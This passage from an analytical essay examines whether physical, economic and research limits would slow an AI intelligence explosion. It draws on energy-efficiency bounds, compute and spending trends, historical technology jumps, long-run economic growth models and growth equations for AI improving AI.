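Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule is enough for at most about $3.5\times10^{20}$ erasures. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because it turns two numbers into one. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers. That would limit conventional machines to about $3\times10^{19}$ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about $10^{13}$ by the note's estimate,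 so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about three million.

If chips kept improving at the recent rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), they would reach Landauer's bound in about 44 years.

Silicon will probably stall much earlier. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the floor for CMOS, the type of circuit in practically all of today's processors. A transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably. Even a 4-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 transistors to switch, and charging the wires between them probably costs more than the switching. Adding these costs gave a central estimate of $4.7\times10^{15}$ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy, so the equivalent figure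 is $2.9\times10^{14}$. The H100, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick, manages $1.4\times10^{12}$:

$$\frac{2.9\times10^{14}}{1.4\times10^{12}}\approx 207$$

Improving at 40% a year, a 207-fold gain takes about 16 years. The one-standard-deviation range around this estimate is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold, or 11 to 21 years of improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle also beat Landauer's bound, but engineers would have to redesign circuits substantially to use it.

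The speed of light is a closer constraint on chip design. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock, so designers can't spread a processor out without slowing it down. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) makes a comparison with the human brain. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, and light covers 300 kilometres in that time. A machine that signalled in the same pattern a thousand times faster would have a microsecond for each exchange. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, roughly the size of a large data centre, so the speed of light leaves room for machines that think much faster than people.

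### Chips, memory, power and money

Present limits are tighter, but they have been loosening quickly. In January 2026, the world's AI chips together had more computing power than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This was slower than the surge of 2023. Some suppliers have grown faster. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and a more powerful design accounted for the rest.

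Chip performance per dollar is also growing, by about 49% a year according to an Epoch AI estimate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but is roughly 200 times as powerful.

Memory can limit a chip's performance even when the chip could do more arithmetic. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, fetching a 16-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 500 times as much energy as doing one operation on it. A processor that must constantly fetch new numbers will use most of its time and power moving data. Epoch AI has begun to estimate how much work chips can do when they run AI agents, taking into account memory and the links between chips. In November 2026 it reported that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Memory and communication therefore seem to have been improving faster than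 arithmetic, at least for this kind of work.

Electricity will become a harder constraint if growth continues. When the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year and their efficiency 1.4-fold, their demand for power grows about 1.8-fold. Forethought put AI's share of the world's electricity at 0.1–0.3% in 2025 and thought it could perhaps rise a hundredfold, which would take about eight years at 1.8-fold a year. A hundredfold increase on 10 gigawatts is 1,000 gigawatts, the output of about a thousand large nuclear reactors. Individual companies can grow faster for a while because they start small. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts during 2024.

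So far, chips have cost much more than the electricity they use. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. But the need for electricity limits how far cheaper chips can lower the price of computing. Even if chips were free, the same work would still cost about a tenth as much as before, unless chips became more efficient or power cheaper.

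Money will limit AI progress before physics does. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year. That rate can't last long, because annual investment in AI is already in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Starting from $400 billion, spending would pass the world's yearly output, roughly $110 trillion, in a little over six years. Either spending growth slows within a few years, or AI starts to raise world output enough to pay for more of itself.

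### What slower growth in computing would do

The consequences depend on how much of recent progress came from computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which nearly all of it did, directly or indirectly. A model's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and further improvements get harder to find. A fixed amount of experimental compute would therefore yield slower and slower progress, and algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. In the long run this gives

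$$g_{\text{horizon}}=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_{\text{compute}}$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute when algorithms stay the same, and $\lambda/\beta$ measures how strongly algorithms respond to experimental compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. A horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

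The formula requires $\gamma$ to be constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their training methods. A single value of $\gamma$, about 0.45, fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains tapered a little at the top of that range.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of the 2029 that the old trend implied. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the old trend implied. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. If the tapering at the top is real, the delays are longer, and a one-week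 horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

This is good evidence that a chip shortage could slow AI down a lot, but it has little bearing on whether automated research could make up for the shortage. The model leaves out research labour, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed up progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. When they add human labour in an appendix, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they assume that the number of staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, and AI researchers who could be copied could multiply much faster.

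### Loosemore and Goertzel's replies

The arguments about limits predate the data. In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven factors that might hold back self-improving AI and asked which would matter most. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that none was likely to stop an intelligence explosion.

| Possible limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and available investment | Governments and companies would pay for a working human-level AI whatever state the economy was in |
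| Slow experiments | Cleverer researchers would find quicker ways to get the same information |
| Complexity of software | AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
| Available hardware | If the first systems needed supercomputers, there would be few copies, but this would slow only the early stage |
| Bandwidth | AI systems could divide the research into separate parts, and signals inside each system could become much faster before capacity ran short |
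| Delays from the speed of light | Brains signal so slowly that electronics has plenty of room |

*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* gives a reply on investment that has held up well, since the money arrived before strong AI did. Its reply on software is weaker. A poster in the paper's forum discussion complained that it spends too little time on software, and raised the possibility that some classes of problem are irreducibly harder than others. If designing better minds involves such problems, a cleverer programmer may still need exponentially more computing power for each step. Faster hardware wouldn't speed this up much, because new chips take far longer to make than new code.

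Loosemore and Goertzel argue that more intelligence should bring faster experiments. They reason that research laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be surprising if the laboratories had also, independently, reached the fastest possible rate of experiment. This seems right, but it leaves open how much faster experiments could get. Suppose a project takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for results. Instant thinking would make it four times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the researchers would also have to cut the waiting to about five weeks, which may be possible for a computer simulation but probably isn't for a clinical trial.

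They also set a low bar for what counts as an explosion. They have in mind a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, and would accept even a century-long rise to 1,000 times as "an explosion of sorts". That is about one doubling every ten years. Limits could therefore slow AI severely without refuting their argument, which, like Chalmers's, is compatible with a modest rise.

### Hartmann's S-curve

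In *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, argues that exponential growth always ends, as it does when bacteria reach the side of their dish. Hartmann expects AI progress to follow an S-curve that flattens near the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", for several reasons. Moore's law is slowing. The largest gains in algorithms tend to come early, as they did with programs for sorting lists. Developers have already used much of the best written data, and new knowledge requires slow work in the real world because simulations aren't accurate enough to replace that work. The world is also so unpredictable that even a far more intelligent system couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead.

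Everyone should accept the S-curve, but whether it implies a modest rise depends on the height of the ceiling. Let $A$ be AI capability, measured by some multiplying quantity such as effective compute, and let $K$ be the ceiling. Suppose that AI researchers would multiply the old growth rate $g$ by ten if there were no ceiling:

$$\text{growth rate}=10\,g\left(1-\frac{A}{K}\right)$$

The table counts human level as 1 and takes the old pace to be tenfold a year.

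| Ceiling | Pace on reaching human level | Level at which the pace becomes modest | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 times the old pace | already modest | none |
| 2 | 5 times | 1.4 | 2 weeks |
| 10 | 9 times | 7 | 7 weeks |
| 1,000 | almost 10 times | 700 | 4 months |
| $10^{12}$ | almost 10 times | $7\times10^{11}$ | 15 months |

The ceiling alone would keep the rise modest only if it were less than about 1.4 times human level. With a ceiling at ten times human level, progress is nearly steep for a few weeks and then stops, having raised AI less than tenfold. In practice, the time needed to train new models would spread out even that rise. The example partly supports Hartmann, because a ceiling within an order of magnitude of human level would make a steep phase short and fairly harmless, though a ceiling a thousand or more times human level would not. The tenfold speed-up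 in the example is an assumption, and an S-curve is not evidence for or against it.

One reader who replied to Hartmann also expected an S-curve, but one that levels off far above human level. There are decent reasons to expect such a high ceiling, because computers don't share several limits on human intelligence: neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and human reasoning is prone to biases.

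Hartmann's strongest point is that models need exponentially more data for steady improvement, so if developers have used, say, a tenth of all books and web pages, the rest allows only one more tenfold increase. *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, replies that people learn from much less data than AI does, so better methods must exist, and a shortage would delay developers only until they found them. This shows that the obstacle is removable, but finding such methods could take a year or twenty. Hartmann also suspects that evolution did much of the brain's training in advance, in which case a child's own experience is only part of the data behind human learning. However, the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so whatever evolution passes on must be very compact.

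The claim that new knowledge requires slow work in the physical world applies more to some fields than others. Such work is a serious obstacle to using AI to discover drugs. It slows AI research less, because most experiments in that field are programs, which need chips but not test tubes or patients. The unpredictability of the weather limits what a superintelligence could do, but it has almost no effect on how quickly researchers could build one.

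Another argument for a modest rise is that many of the technologies growth depends on are already close to their physical limits. The physicist Tom Murphy points to electric motors, pumps, batteries and power lines, which often run at around 90% efficiency. A motor that wastes a tenth of its power can deliver at most 11% more from the same supply. Communication has already reached the speed of light. Once machines can't be improved, an economy can grow only by building more of them, which is slow. But other technologies are far from their limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a perfect heat pump would deliver about 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, and real ones deliver about four. Crushing rock, an early step in producing most metals, is about 1% efficient. The limits on motors may well slow the growth of factories and power grids, but AI training algorithms can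 improve without better motors.

### Three feedback loops

Physical and resource limits affect some kinds of AI progress more than others. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the feedback loop of AI improving AI into three loops and estimates the room left for progress in each, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute.

| Loop | What AI does | Length of one round | Main limits | Room left |
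|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training methods, data and ways of using models | Days for small changes, about 3 months to train a leading model | Computing for experiments and training; the best possible algorithms | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Does the research of chip designers and the makers of their tools | Many months | Physical tests; refitting factories; energy per operation | About 6 |
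| Chip production | Runs robots that mine materials and build and operate factories | Years | Construction, materials and energy | About 5 on Earth, and 9 more with all the Sun's output |

Forethought expects AI to automate the software research loop first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research takes place entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own staff's work as training data. Chip research relies more on physical tests and on skills that specialists pass on in person. Chip production requires advanced robots, which have improved slowly. *The industrial explosion* suggests that before those robots are available, AI could raise output somewhat by directing human manual workers, up to the limit of what people can physically do.

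A feedback loop speeds up by itself if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles its output. Forethought gives software about a 50% chance of meeting this condition, chip technology 65% and chip production 80%. Production has the highest chance because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots increases output further. When the loops work together, the chance rises to about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and 90% for all three. These are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

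The feedback loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slowest to take effect. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, AI progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only once robots are building factories on a large scale. In the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves by three orders of magnitude, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips. Progress in the first year after full automation could therefore be modest or steep, depending on the scenario, even though all three end in very fast progress.

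The software loop is fast enough for a steep rise. Algorithms have recently become 3 times as efficient each year. At ten times that pace, they would become about 59,000 times as efficient in one year. If each round of the loop took three months, each would need to make training about 16 times as efficient, which is a large gain for one round. But rounds could also become shorter, since a 16-fold gain would let developers retrain a model of the old quality in under a week.

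How far the loop could go is much less certain. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take $10^{29}$ operations to train, compared with $10^{24}$ for a person's lifetime of learning, which leaves five orders of magnitude before AI learns as efficiently as people do. It adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, and takes the middle of that range. The upper half of the estimate is mostly guesswork, but five orders of magnitude alone would be about five years of progress at the recent pace of tenfold a year.

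### Software on a fixed stock of chips

Those who expect steep acceleration answer most of the limits above with Yudkowsky's premise that AI can make large gains on hardware it already has. They cite the brain as evidence that much better software is possible. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a person runs on about 100 watts, as much as a large light bulb.

Combining this with Forethought's figures shows that the brain learns with less energy than AI mainly because it uses fewer operations. Thirty years at 100 watts comes to about $10^{11}$ joules, the energy used for the $10^{24}$ operations of a lifetime's learning. Training a system with $10^{29}$ operations on H100s would take about $7\times10^{16}$ joules even if the chips never idled, or some 700,000 times as much. A factor of 7 comes from the energy used per operation, and the remaining factor of 100,000 comes from the number of operations,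 which depends on software. If these figures are roughly right, general intelligence does not require exotic chips or vast amounts of power.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how many operations a brain performs, each of those operations may do more than a chip's, and the comparison leaves out evolution's share of the brain's training. It is also slightly biased against AI, because developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow, while every person has to learn from scratch.

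Researchers at Epoch AI have done empirical work on whether AI software progress could speed up steeply. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls it plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all of AI research, and finds no bottleneck clearly strong enough to prevent this. It is more skeptical that large numbers of brilliant AI workers could then produce radical physical technologies within a couple of years. A steep rise in AI ability could therefore come well before comparable changes in factories, medicine or energy.

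The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how quickly anyone could work out how to do it. The best evidence on the speed of discovery is an estimate, cited in *If Anyone Builds It*, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But researchers' experimental compute also grew enormously over those years, and how much of the progress they could have made without that growth is still disputed.

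## What the history of technology and evolution suggests

AI software has only a short record, none of it from a time when AI did most of the research. People on both sides of the debate cite the much longer records of other technologies, the world economy and human evolution. Each comparison is useful only to the extent that what drove progress then resembles what would drive it in AI.

### Chips: more researchers for the same progress

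Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether research has been getting harder. They split growth into two parts:

$$\text{growth rate}=\text{research productivity}\times\text{effective number of researchers}$$

Their best-known case is Moore's law. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' spending on chip research by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which gives the number of people the money could have hired. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but the number of researchers needed grew more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, so each one contributed less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. According to NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, research productivity fell by 6.8% a year for chips and by 4 to 6% a year for the main American crops, whose yields rose steadily by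 about 1.5% a year. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) that found the same pattern outside the United States.

AI research also fitted the pattern before the era of chatbots. Clancy, who writes about the economics of innovation, describes a study by Besiroglu (2020) that used 56 measures of progress in computer vision. Research effort rose about tenfold, but progress did not speed up. The same was true of language processing.

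The 18-fold increase in research effort kept progress in chips from slowing down but did not speed it up. But that increase took more than four decades, and AI could add researchers much faster. Suppose the number of chip researchers suddenly rose tenfold and then stayed constant, while research productivity kept halving with every five doublings of chip density, as it roughly did in the past. Progress would start at ten times the old pace, fall to six times after a year and three times after a little over three years, and return to the old pace after thirteen years. The actual speedup would be smaller, because ten times as many people would duplicate some of each other's work.

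For progress to keep accelerating, the number of researchers has to keep growing quickly. Human researchers take more than twenty years to raise and train, and better chips don't produce more of them. AI researchers run on chips, so better chips or more efficient algorithms would allow more copies to work at once. Historically, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If each of those five doublings had also doubled the number of researchers, effort would have grown far faster than was needed to maintain the pace of progress, and progress would have sped up.

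This is the main reason to doubt that Moore's law is a good guide to automated research. Moore's law is still a good guide to how quickly ideas get harder to find, and it is evidence against the view that a fixed number of AI researchers would produce lasting acceleration.

### Jumps in older technologies

Chip density rose smoothly, but some technologies have advanced in leaps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridges to explosives. The researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, and then found historical data on them. They measured each jump in years ahead of the previous trend. For example, if a quantity has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has jumped 95 years, because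 it made 100 years of progress in five.

Ten events clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead. They include the first great Egyptian pyramid, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. Of the trends, 32% had at least one such jump.

That third probably overstates the chance that an arbitrary technology will jump, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He considered 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, and guessed that about four would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, though he thought four might be too many. Grace (2020) calculated in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, clear jump in about 0.1% of years, or a chance of about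 1% per decade.

A yearly rate probably understates the chance of a large jump in AI, because AI makes a lot of progress in a decade. Grace also found that large, clear jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend, which makes them uncommon but not extremely rare by that measure.

Progress may go back to its old pace after a jump, but Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The AI Impacts data include these changes:

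| Trend | Pace before | Pace after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books produced in western Europe, after the printing press | Doubling every 104 years | Doubling every 43 years | 2.4 times |
| Record airspeed, from 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 times |
| Highest superconducting temperature, from 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 times |
| Record land speed, after the first jet-propelled car | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 times |
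| Brightest artificial light, from about 1943 | 0.5% a year | 90% a year | About 130 times |

Steep acceleration therefore has precedents, at least in single measures of performance. The three middle rows use absolute units, which make the change look larger than counting doublings would. The spurts came from new physical principles, such as those behind jet engines, new superconducting materials and lasers. None of these technologies could design better versions of itself, so the spurts are evidence about sudden discoveries but provide little evidence about self-improvement.

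Jumps were most common in particular features of a product, such as the size of a ship, with 4.6 per trend against 0.7 for everything else. In an extreme case, Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War could shoot 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but its payload was small and it could barely hit anything smaller than a city. Builders can often gain a lot on one measure by giving up others. General ability in AI is a broad measure that many companies are already trying hard to improve, which makes a jump less likely. The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 were never more than about four years ahead of trend, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

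The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a more worrying precedent for anyone who expects a gradual rise. Aeroplanes had improved bit by bit since 1903, but until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing, their speed made no difference to how fast people could cross the ocean. The first to make the crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. Automated research could produce a similar jump. AI already writes code much faster than people do, but projects speed up only slightly because people still have to do the slow steps in between. If AI could complete whole projects on its own, they would get the full benefit of its speed at once. Grace thinks people could have foreseen a similar jump, the first intercontinental missile, by watching rocket speeds rise, and time horizons may give the same kind of warning for AI.

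### Ten thousand years of economic growth

The longest record of acceleration is that of the world economy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it has the form

$$\text{growth rate}=s\,y^{B}$$

where $y$ is world output and $s$ is a constant. If $B$ is zero, growth is steady. If $B$ is positive, growth is hyperbolic. Roodman's estimate of $B$ is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect that to happen, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

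*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) proposes that a larger population has more ideas, which everyone can use, and that the resulting technology feeds more people, who have more ideas. If so, the population should have grown at a rate proportional to its size over most of history, and Kremer found that it did. He also compared societies that lost contact with each other when rising seas cut land bridges after the last ice age. Those that started with more people had faster technological change. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only a handful of societies, which differed in many ways besides size.

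Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) observes that an economist in ancient Egypt or Rome with the same data could also have predicted infinite growth in about the early 21st century. Around 1960, economic growth stopped accelerating and population growth began to fall. The usual explanation is that people in richer countries started having fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra people. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this to explain both the long acceleration and the roughly constant growth in output per person that the most advanced economies have had for 150 years.

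The same reasoning can support steep acceleration in AI. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains that when ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires a growing population, and growth accelerates if output itself creates more researchers. A reader of *1960* pointed out that AI systems can copy themselves, so the number of people might stop being the main limit. Roodman notes that total output can accelerate even while the returns to research fall, as long as output keeps adding to all the inputs, including researchers.

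Kremer's loop took thousands of years, though, because every round involved raising children. Copying an AI takes minutes, but each copy needs chips to run on, and the chip supply grows far more slowly. Better algorithms could add copies sooner. The economic record supports the idea that this kind of loop can accelerate, but we can't infer from it how fast a software loop would run.

The early data may not support even that conclusion. Most of the early population figures are educated guesses, although Open Philanthropy mentions in an article on Roodman's work that ancient China and Rome held censuses. The early output figures are even more doubtful. Hanson (2000) relied on a series by the economist Brad De Long, who used a formula to calculate early output from population. Such a formula can create some of the pattern that researchers later find.

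Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* challenges the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. Strict proportionality means a $B$ of 1. Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is well below that, although any value above zero still gives acceleration. It is harder to tell whether the growth rate rose continuously or stayed fairly flat for long periods and then jumped, most obviously in the Industrial Revolution. According to Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, continuous acceleration is a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

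Hanson preferred to model growth as a series of separate modes rather than one smooth curve, with hunting, farming and industry each growing exponentially at a faster rate than the one before. According to Roodman, this led Hanson to suggest that the economy would double in a matter of days in the next mode, while Yudkowsky attributes to him a doubling time of a month to a year. Abandoning the smooth curve therefore keeps the precedent for steep acceleration but removes most of the reason to expect it this century, because two or three past transitions are too few to predict when the next will come.

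Extrapolating smooth curves of this kind can also fail badly. The size of nineteenth-century warships followed a similar curve, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money, was too big for ordinary repair docks, and by many measures held the size record for forty years.

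### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky and others who expect a fast takeoff often cite human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design. The two lineages separated only six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution, yet people have built cities and spacecraft while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. If a small change in brains made humans so much more powerful, a small improvement in AI near the human level might also greatly increase its power.

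Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to make technology or do science. A slightly better inventor has little advantage in a troop of chimpanzees, so chimpanzees are much worse at technology than animals of nearly human intelligence could have been. Once these abilities did improve survival, they advanced quickly because evolution had not developed them before. AI companies, by contrast, already select for useful abilities, so a similar leap is less likely.

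This seems the better explanation of the gap between apes and humans, and the case for it has grown stronger since 2018 because companies now train models specifically to write software and do research. The case is weaker for abilities that nobody trains directly. If keeping a long project on course depends on something that current training barely rewards, that ability could still arrive late and improve fast.

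The timing of human progress also fits a threshold less well than the argument suggests. People with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Most human power came from knowledge that people slowly built up and passed on, and language models already get much of that knowledge from their training text, so they won't get the same gain again.

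Christiano also thinks that culture overtook biological evolution around the time the two were moving at similar speeds. He expects AI to overtake human researchers in the same way, because if AI's contribution were much faster, it would have taken over sooner. Once AI does most of the work, progress would be perhaps twice as fast as before. Yudkowsky disagrees with him about culture and evolution. Even if Christiano is right, his argument implies a modest acceleration only at the handover, and Christiano expects each doubling after that to take less time than the last.

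### Why the comparisons disagree

These cases lead to very different forecasts. Moore's law suggests that more effort will at best hold the pace steady, progress in individual technologies has sped up by between twofold and a hundredfold, and the world economy before 1960 suggests acceleration with no obvious end. Population growth explains much of the difference between the chip industry and the economy. For most of history, economic growth produced more people and so more inventors, but progress in chips did nothing to enlarge the population from which the industry hired its researchers.

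Comparing AI to chips therefore assumes that better AI won't greatly increase the amount of research, while comparing it to the pre-1960 economy assumes it will. Progress would create more AIs that do research, as in the pre-1960 economy, but they would also need chips and experiments. Neither record shows whether their numbers would grow fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the research.

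## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Economists have a standard equation that weighs growing research effort against the growing difficulty of further progress. They developed it to explain innovation in whole economies, and several groups have since used it to model algorithmic efficiency in AI, which doubles whenever the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves.

### The growth equation

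Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example of AI that improves AI. An AI researcher on a fixed stock of chips writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the number of papers needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time, because the number of researchers doubles each time.

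The equation expresses the same contest with two exponents:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent $\lambda$ captures duplicated work. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent $\beta$ captures ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which gives the growth rate:

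$$g=\delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

With a fixed staff and a $\beta$ of 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips do twice as much research. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ gives

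$$g\propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

so growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$ and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, $r=\lambda/\beta$, which they call the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. An $r$ above 1 means self-sustaining acceleration. Forethought's two toy examples correspond to an $r$ of about 0.6 and 1.7.

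Letting $R$ grow with $A$ requires two assumptions. The first is that AI becomes more efficient to run as quickly as it becomes more efficient to train, which Forethought thinks is roughly true. The second is that a larger number of researchers can make up for lower ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and therefore keeps the share of tasks that AI can do separate from how efficiently it does them. The simpler equation is still a good starting point because it shows how much can depend on a single parameter.

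### Three values of r

In the table, $\lambda$ is 0.6 and one unit of time is how long the first doubling takes. "Diverges" means growth becomes infinite in the equation.

| r | β | Each doubling compared with the last | What happens | Gain in efficiency by the time the pace is ten times the starting pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | Pace halves after about 9 first-doubling times | Never gets there |
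| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | Diverges after about 15 | 10 billion-fold |
| 3 | 0.2 | 24% shorter | Diverges after about 4 | About 300-fold |

Algorithmic efficiency has recently tripled each year, or doubled every 7.6 months. If AI took over the research at that pace and $r$ were 1.2, progress would be three times as fast after about six years and ten times as fast after eight and a half. About a year later, the modeled rate of progress would become infinite. Self-sustaining acceleration could therefore remain modest for most of a decade. With an $r$ of 3, the pace would triple in under two years and rise tenfold in a little over two.

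The efficiency gains in the last column may matter more than the dates. At an $r$ of 1.2, algorithms have to become 10 billion times as efficient before progress is steep, which would take ten of the roughly twelve orders of magnitude of improvement that Forethought estimated are available in software. An explosion with an $r$ only slightly above 1 could therefore use up most of the available improvements before it became steep.

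The amount of duplicated work also affects how quickly progress accelerates, though $r$ alone determines whether it accelerates at all. If researchers never duplicated each other's work, $\lambda$ would be 1, and an $r$ of 3 would make each doubling 37% shorter than the last instead of 24%. Forethought's published examples use $\lambda = 1$.

### The jump when AI takes over

These cases start at the recent pace, but automating research would probably raise the pace immediately. Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one copy, so a company could use its training chips to run many copies. In 2025, Forethought estimated that the compute used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

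If this multiplies research effort by 100 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the pace rises by a factor of $100^{0.6}$, or about 16, whatever the value of $r$. The first doubling then takes about two weeks.

| r | After a hundredfold jump in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Pace stays at least 10 times the old one for about 2.5 months and at least 3 times for about 19 months |
| 1.2 | Diverges after about 7 months |
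| 3 | Diverges after about 2 months |

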